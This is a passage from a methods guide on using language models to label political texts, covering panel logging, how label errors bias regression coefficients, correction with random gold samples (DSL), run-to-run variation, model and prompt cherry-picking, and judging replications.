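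| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Position in the procedure | Speech, repetition of the panel, agent and round |
| Agent | Model, role prompt and any instruction about tone |
| Input from others | The exact text the agent received, after any shortening, and its order |
| Labels | Each agent's label in every round, starting with the independent one |
| Reasons | The full reply, including any passage quoted from the speech |
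| End of discussion | The stopping rule and what triggered it |
| Final decision | The voting rule, or the judge's prompt and full reply |

The exact input matters because scripts often shorten the text they pass on. In the standard medical panel, each step received at most the first 500 characters of an earlier analysis.

*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) shows how gaps in a log limit later work. The archived debates it tried to reanalyse lacked the individual agents' answers, so nobody could score them again with another method. It also found that a condition labelled "temperature zero" had used a temperature of 0.7 for the first answers. The log therefore needs the temperature of every call, not just one setting for the whole panel.

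Parsing errors do more damage in a panel than in a single call, because a misread label can influence the other agents. In the mixed medical panel, the original parser found no label in about 17 percent of the revised answers. Nguyen and colleagues had saved the full replies and could recover nearly all of the missing labels. In two other sets of runs, the script had passed misread votes on to the next step, so they had to repeat the later steps. Repeating them changed the smallest model's final answers on 13 to 15 percent of the questions.

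### When a panel is worth its cost

A panel that makes nine calls uses more tokens than nine independent labels, because each agent's prompt includes the others' reasoning as well as the speech. The panel can also take longer, since each round has to wait for the one before, while independent calls can run at the same time.

The political scientist can compare the panel with the vote of nine on 200 speeches that have gold labels. She runs each method twice on every speech, which takes 7,200 calls in total. She then measures each method's accuracy against the gold labels and counts how often its two runs agree. With 200 speeches, an agreement rate of 93 percent has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so she will not be able to detect small differences. She should adopt the panel only if it is more accurate than the vote and about as stable.

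A panel is most likely to help when one agent can show the others something they can check, such as an insulting phrase near the end of a long speech. It helps little if the agents disagree because the definition of incivility is vague.

Discussing only the disputed speeches avoids most of the panel calls. She could collect five independent labels for each of the 1,000 speeches and accept any label that appears at least four times. If 100 speeches remain, sending them to panels adds 900 calls to the first 5,000, compared with 9,000 calls for sending every speech to a panel. Nguyen and colleagues tested this rule and found it more accurate than discussing every question, although in one of the six comparisons the gain was too small to rule out chance. It was clearly better than a plain vote of five in only one of the six, by two percentage points. Unless her own test shows a larger gain, the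 independent vote is the better default.

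## Carrying the variation into the study's results, and judging a replication

The political scientist needs her labels to estimate the gap in incivility between the parties. Two runs can disagree on dozens of speeches and still give the same gap if the errors affect both parties alike. If the errors affect one party more than the other, the gap can be wrong even when the labels never change between runs.

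### How label errors reach the coefficient

If party is the only predictor, the coefficient is the difference between the two parties' shares of uncivil speeches. Count a civil speech that the model labels "uncivil" as an error of +1, an uncivil speech that it labels "civil" as −1, and a correct label as 0. With $\bar e_1$ and $\bar e_2$ for the average error in each party's speeches,

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}+(\bar e_1-\bar e_2)$$

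Suppose each party gave 500 speeches, and expert coders would call 110 of the first party's and 90 of the second party's uncivil. The true gap is then 4 percentage points. The table shows how three patterns of error affect the measured gap (all numbers are illustrative).

| The model's errors | Labelled uncivil, first party | Labelled uncivil, second party | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In each party, it misses 20 uncivil speeches and wrongly flags 20 civil ones | 110 | 90 | 4.0 points |
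| In each party, it misses 20% of uncivil speeches and wrongly flags 10% of civil ones | 127 | 113 | 2.8 points |
| It misses 40 uncivil speeches from the first party and 10 from the second | 70 | 80 | −2.0 points |

In the top row, the errors cancel within each party, so the gap doesn't change. In the middle row, the error rates are the same for both parties, but the gap shrinks by 30 percent because the model misses more uncivil speeches from the party that has more of them and wrongly flags fewer of that party's civil speeches.

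The bottom row could arise if the first party's speakers use more sarcasm and the model labels sarcastic remarks by their literal meaning. The model labels 95 percent of the speeches correctly and may return identical labels in every run, but the estimated gap still has the wrong sign.

Random variation between runs does less harm. Suppose 100 speeches are borderline, 50 from each party, and the model labels each one "uncivil" in 40 percent of runs. The gap then varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 1 point. The ordinary standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points. It already includes this noise if the draws for different speeches are independent, but not noise that many speeches share, for example because the provider updated the model halfway through the labeling.

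If the model's output is a predictor in the regression, random errors also bias the coefficient. Say the political scientist has the model rate incivility from 0 to 100 and asks whether ruder speeches get more press coverage. If the true ratings have variance $V$ and the random errors have variance $V_e$, she can expect to find only $V/(V+V_e)$ of the true effect. If the errors make up a fifth of the variance in the model's ratings, the estimate will be 20 percent too small.

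### Ten sets of labels with the wrong sign

Errors related to party caused the reversed result for the tweets by members of the US Congress. The coefficient for Republicans was negative with the human labels but positive with all ten sets of model labels, and eight of the positive coefficients were significant. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera controlled for the member's chamber and gender, and gave the generative models labelled examples in some configurations but not in others.

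With examples in the prompt, Mistral overstated the coefficient by 0.232, or about 23 percentage points. GPT-5.5-mini without examples mislabelled 48 percent of the tweets, and its errors were strongly related to party. RoBERTa, which was trained on the coders' own labels, came close to the human result without correction.

Agreement among the ten configurations was weak evidence that the finding was robust, because generative models tend to mislabel the same tweets. A careful researcher could have run all ten, reported every one, and still relied on their agreement. The comparison treats the human labels as correct, so if the coders were stricter with one party, their labels would account for part of the reversal.

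No model was reliably right across tasks. For the articles about political threats, GPT-5.5 with examples nearly matched the human result, while RoBERTa's estimate was slightly too high. For political advertisements, RoBERTa and the best generative models all came close. Researchers need gold labels to tell which of these situations they are in.

### Rerunning the regression for every set of labels

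The political scientist should run her regression separately on the labels from each combination of model, prompt and run before pooling. With three models, six prompts and two runs per prompt, she gets 36 party coefficients. She reports their median and range, how many are positive, how many are significant, and how much of the spread comes from runs, prompts and models. A specification curve shows all of this in one figure. The range is not a confidence interval, because an error shared by all 36 coefficients does not widen it.

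One of these analyses has to be the main one, and she should choose it before she sees any coefficient. A dated, public plan can fix the following:

1. The hypothesis, the regression formula and the statistical test.
2. The models, prompts and settings, or the rule for choosing among them on the gold-labelled speeches.
3. The number of runs, the pooling rule and the parsing rule.
4. The size of the gold sample, how she will draw it, and how she will correct the regression with it.
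5. The alternative analyses that she will report whatever they show.

The spread of the coefficients depends a good deal on the concept. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. All the models got identical instructions and ran at temperature 0. The rank correlation between two models averaged only 0.52 across 13 measures, with 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity.

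They then related each model's scores to the movement of the company's share price around the call. For sentiment and uncertainty, the sign and significance of the effect were the same for all seven models, although its size varied by up to 60 percent. For some other measures, the sign and significance depended on the model.

A precise rule did not help in one task, where the models had to count specific words, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide the count by the length of the text. The average correlation was 0.23, the lowest of all 13 measures, possibly because language models count badly. If so, a researcher should have the model mark the words and then count them with ordinary code.

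About a third of the variation in scores came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, which doesn't change the slope of a regression because it only adds a constant to every score. Another third came from models responding differently to particular calls, which can change the slope. Averaging all seven models made the ranking of calls reliable by a conventional standard for ten measures, but made the level of the scores reliable for only five. The average is therefore more suitable for comparing companies than for stating how uncertain managers are in absolute terms.

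Economists face the same problem when they ask models how exposed each occupation is to AI. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, three leading models applied the same scoring guide to identical work tasks, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. Depending on the model, the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold in size in a regression on individual workers, and went from significantly negative to positive but insignificant in a regression on counties.

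### Correcting the regression with a random gold sample

A researcher who has gold labels for some of her texts can use them to correct the coefficient itself. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning, or DSL. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the speeches, and record the probability $\pi_i$ with which each speech could enter it.
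2. Have experts label the sample.
3. Use these gold labels to fit a formula that predicts the experts' label from the language model's label, the party and anything else known about the speech. Fit it in parts, so that no speech's own gold label influences its prediction.
4. Compute a corrected outcome for every speech.
5. Regress the corrected outcome on party.

With $\hat g_i$ for the prediction, $Y_i$ for the experts' label (1 for "uncivil", 0 for "civil"), and $R_i$ equal to 1 if the experts labelled the speech and 0 otherwise, the corrected outcome is

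$$\tilde Y_i=\hat g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat g_i)$$

The formula leaves the prediction unchanged for a speech the experts did not read. For a speech they did read, it adds the prediction's error, multiplied by $1/\pi_i$ because the speech also represents similar speeches they did not read.

In the sarcastic party example, suppose the experts label 200 random speeches, 100 from each party. Each speech had a 20 percent chance of selection, so $1/\pi_i$ is 5. For simplicity, let the prediction be the model's own label. The model labelled 70 of the first party's speeches "uncivil" but missed incivility in another 8 percent of that party's speeches, so the experts should find about eight misses among the 100 they read. Each miss gets a corrected outcome of 0 + 5 × (1 − 0) = 5. The party's total is then 70 + 8 × 5 = 110, which is the true number. For the second party, the experts find about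 two misses, and the total is 80 + 2 × 5 = 90.

The correction has a price in precision. The table assumes that the gold sample happens to contain exactly these proportions.

| Labels in the regression | Estimated gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | −2.0 points | −6.4 to 2.4 |
| Model's labels with DSL, 200 gold labels | 4.0 points | −3.4 to 11.4 |
| The 200 gold labels alone | 4.0 points | −7.1 to 15.1 |
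| Gold labels for all 1,000 speeches | 4.0 points | −1.0 to 9.0 |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, and it excludes the true gap of 4 points. Egami and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with labels that were 90 percent accurate, where 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true coefficient only 40 percent of the time. They say uncorrected labels give valid results only if the errors are random and average zero at every value of the predictors, which they consider rare.

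With DSL, the intervals are valid in large samples however biased the language model is, provided the researcher knows every text's chance of being selected for expert labelling and no text has a chance of zero. If the experts label only the easiest speeches, or only those from the latest session, the intervals may no longer be valid. The researcher can still favour some speeches. For instance, she could give speeches on which her models disagree a 50 percent chance of selection and all others 15 percent. The formula would then multiply the errors in the first group by 2 and those in the second by about 6.7.

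#### When the correction beats hand labels alone

In the example, DSL gives a much narrower interval than the 200 gold labels alone because the model labels 95 percent of the speeches correctly. If the prediction is simply the model's label, DSL narrows the interval only when the share of mislabelled texts is smaller than the variance of the experts' labels. With 20 percent of speeches uncivil, that variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so if the model mislabels more than 16 percent of the speeches, DSL gives a wider interval than the gold labels alone. A fitted prediction can reduce this loss of precision by giving poor labels little weight. The political scientist can estimate the model's error rate from her gold sample and work out whether DSL would help before she pays to label the rest.

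The tweets fall on the wrong side of this threshold. DSL brought the estimate from every configuration to within about 0.02 of the human result, even for the model that mislabelled 48 percent of the tweets. But the intervals were wide, and their width depended heavily on the model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore tried an ensemble. They fitted a logistic regression on half of the tweets to predict the human label from the labels of three open-weight models, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. They then used its probabilities for the second half as the predictions in DSL. The table gives the average width of the 95 percent interval for the party coefficient when 10 percent of the tweets in the second half had hand labels.

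| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| DSL with the worst single model | 0.46 |
| DSL with the best single model | 0.30 |
| DSL with the stacked ensemble | About 0.23 |
| The hand labels alone | 0.25 |
| Hand labels for every tweet | 0.08 |

The ensemble's intervals were 23 percent narrower than those of the best single model. The gain was 24 percent when 20 percent of the tweets were hand-labelled, and 15 percent when half were. Gains were smaller on the threat articles and the advertisements. With an ensemble, the researcher also doesn't have to pick a model.

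Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe the ensemble's intervals as indistinguishable from those of the hand labels alone, so for this regression, adding three language models and a correction gained the researcher little. The test also favoured the ensemble, because they fitted its weights on about 1,400 human labels, which a researcher with a small gold sample would not have. They note that she could use the same sample to fit the weights and correct the regression, if she fits in parts as in DSL, but the 23 percent comes from weights fitted on the 1,400 labels.

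They also suggest using RoBERTa's labels as the predictions in DSL. On average, a generative model needed hand labels for 18.8 percent of the texts to match the interval RoBERTa gave with 10 percent. RoBERTa needs a large training set of its own, so this suits a researcher with many thousands of texts and the money to label a few thousand of them.

### Does variation between runs matter?

Researchers in finance and economics give different impressions of how much harm variation between runs can do. Coqueret and colleagues argue for treating outputs as draws from a distribution. As part of that argument, they had language models classify the sentiment of corporate filings and examined how variation in the labels affects regressions that use them. Wang and Wang simulated regressions on the length of model-written summaries and call the resulting inferences remarkably robust. Variation between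 runs produced a false positive in 1.28 percent of the simulated regressions and hid a real effect in 1.38 percent.

Both can be right, since the result of a single run is still a random draw even when results vary little between runs. How much this variation matters depends first on how close the result is to the threshold of significance. In the study of the speeches, the gap has to reach about 5 points to be significant. If it averages 4 points over many runs with a standard deviation of 1, about one run in six will be significant, and a colleague who repeats one of those runs will probably get a non-significant result. If the gap averages 10 points with the same standard deviation, practically every run will be significant.

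The effect of variation between runs also depends on the kind of output. Summary length probably varies much less between runs than between documents. If it is used as a predictor, the noise then barely shrinks its coefficient, because the factor $V/(V+V_e)$ is close to 1. A yes-or-no label either stays the same or flips, and if it flips mostly on speeches from one party, even a few dozen changes can move the coefficient.

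Wang and Wang's simulation also leaves out any error that the model repeats in every run. The large reversals in this literature come from changing the model or the prompt, or from comparing the labels with human ones. Boustanifar and Mansouri ran everything at temperature 0 and still found that whether results were positive or negative depended on the model.

Unless its results are borderline, a labelling study usually needs only a few runs to check that run noise is small, and the rest of the budget is better spent on gold labels and a second model.

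### Choosing the favourable result

Suppose the political scientist makes five runs and reports only the one with the largest gap. If the gap averages 4 points across runs, with a standard deviation of 1, her chance of a significant result rises from one in six to about 60 percent. Reporting all the runs, or pooling them by a rule fixed in advance, prevents this kind of G-hacking.

A researcher can change her results far more by choosing among models and prompts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, all at temperature 0. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each result with the one from human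 labels.

| What a researcher could arrange | Share of hypotheses, all 18 models | Share, seven best models |
|---|---|---|
| A significant effect where the human labels show none | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| No significant effect where the human labels show one | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| A significant effect in the opposite direction | 68.3% | Not given here |

Part of this comes from the number of tries. With 18 models and five prompts, a researcher has 90. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one would be 99 percent, even with unbiased labels. The tries are not independent, because all the models read the same texts, but their number still makes the 94.4 percent less surprising than it looks.

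The error rates for honest researchers are a better guide to the quality of the labels. With GPT-4o and a prompt picked at random, a hypothesis with no effect in the human labels came out significant 26 percent of the time, about five times the usual rate. A real effect disappeared 32 percent of the time and reversed 4 percent of the time. Baumann and colleagues combine these rates into an overall risk of a wrong conclusion, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. This risk ranged from 31 percent for the best models to about 50 percent for the smallest. When the model found a real effect with the right sign, the estimated size was typically off by 40 percent or more.

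High accuracy reduced the risk but did not remove it. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still carried a 50 percent risk. The risk was greatest near the threshold, where error rates approached 70 percent. Agreement among the human coders did not predict which tasks were safe.

These rates call for some caution. Baumann and colleagues count an effect as absent whenever the human labels give a p-value above 0.05, so some of the "false positives" may be real effects that the human labels missed. They report that their estimates hold up when they allow for this. The models they tested are also well behind current ones. Newer models may do better, though Boustanifar and Mansouri found that moving to frontier models reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it, and the models that produced the reversed result on the tweets include some as recent as GPT-5.5.

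Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering the models, prompts and settings, and reporting every configuration. They advise reviewers to be suspicious of a study that reports a single configuration without justifying it. But a researcher can privately label 1,000 speeches in a few minutes, look at the coefficients, and only then write her preregistration plan, and nobody could tell from the article.

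A random gold sample makes this kind of cheating less rewarding, because the correction pulls the coefficients from all the configurations towards the same value. It also protects honest researchers against false positives, but makes them miss more real effects. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, DSL and a related method raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no language model gave the lowest overall risk, about 20 percent. That agrees with the intervals for the tweets. Going by the break-even rule, the likely reason is that many of the model's labels were too inaccurate to add much to the human ones.

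### When a replication succeeds

A replication of a study that used a commercial API has to be judged by margins set in advance. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask for margins on average performance, its spread, disagreement over individual texts and the regression coefficients. They suggest, for example, that average performance should fall within two standard deviations of the original mean.

Suppose the political scientist made ten runs and published the results shown in the second column of the table, with the margins in the third. Two colleagues, Anna and Ben, each make ten runs. The figures are illustrative.

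| Measure | Original | Margin | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean F1 score | 0.780 | 0.768 to 0.792 | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| Standard deviation of F1 between runs | 0.006 | 0.003 to 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Speeches on which two runs differ | 48 | At most 60 | 50 | 97 |
| Mean party gap | 4.0 points | 2.0 to 6.0 | 4.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Verdict | | | Pass | Fail |

The third row compares the original study's runs with each other, and each of Anna's and Ben's runs with each of the original ones. If the same model produced both sets, a new run should differ from an old one about as often as two old runs differ from each other, and Anna's runs fit this pattern.

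Ben's F1 score is slightly higher than the original, so he would have passed a check on accuracy alone. But his labels differ on twice as many speeches, and the gap between the parties has nearly disappeared. Perhaps the provider updated the model, and it now detects sarcasm in one party's speeches but makes new mistakes in the other's. Ben should compare the model names and dates in the two logs before he concludes that the original finding was wrong.

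A margin of two standard deviations is loose for an average, because the mean of ten runs varies much less than a single run does. If nothing has changed, the difference between two such means has a standard deviation only 0.45 times that of single runs. The party gap has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, so a margin of 0.9 points would accept about 95 percent of true replications and catch much smaller changes than a margin of 2 points would. The band for the spread, from half the original to double, is about the range expected from chance alone with ten runs on each side.

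A margin based only on the original spread also makes a sloppy study easier to replicate. If the party gap had a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, a margin of two standard deviations would run from −4 to 12 points, and a replication could reverse the finding and still pass. The plan should therefore add a fixed limit, such as requiring the replication's gap to be within 2 points of the original and have the same sign.

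None of these checks detects an error that the original and the replication share, such as the missed sarcasm. Anna needs gold labels to find such errors, so the original researcher should publish her gold labels and each speech's probability of selection. Anna can then repeat the correction and, if she has the money, draw a new random sample and have different experts label it.
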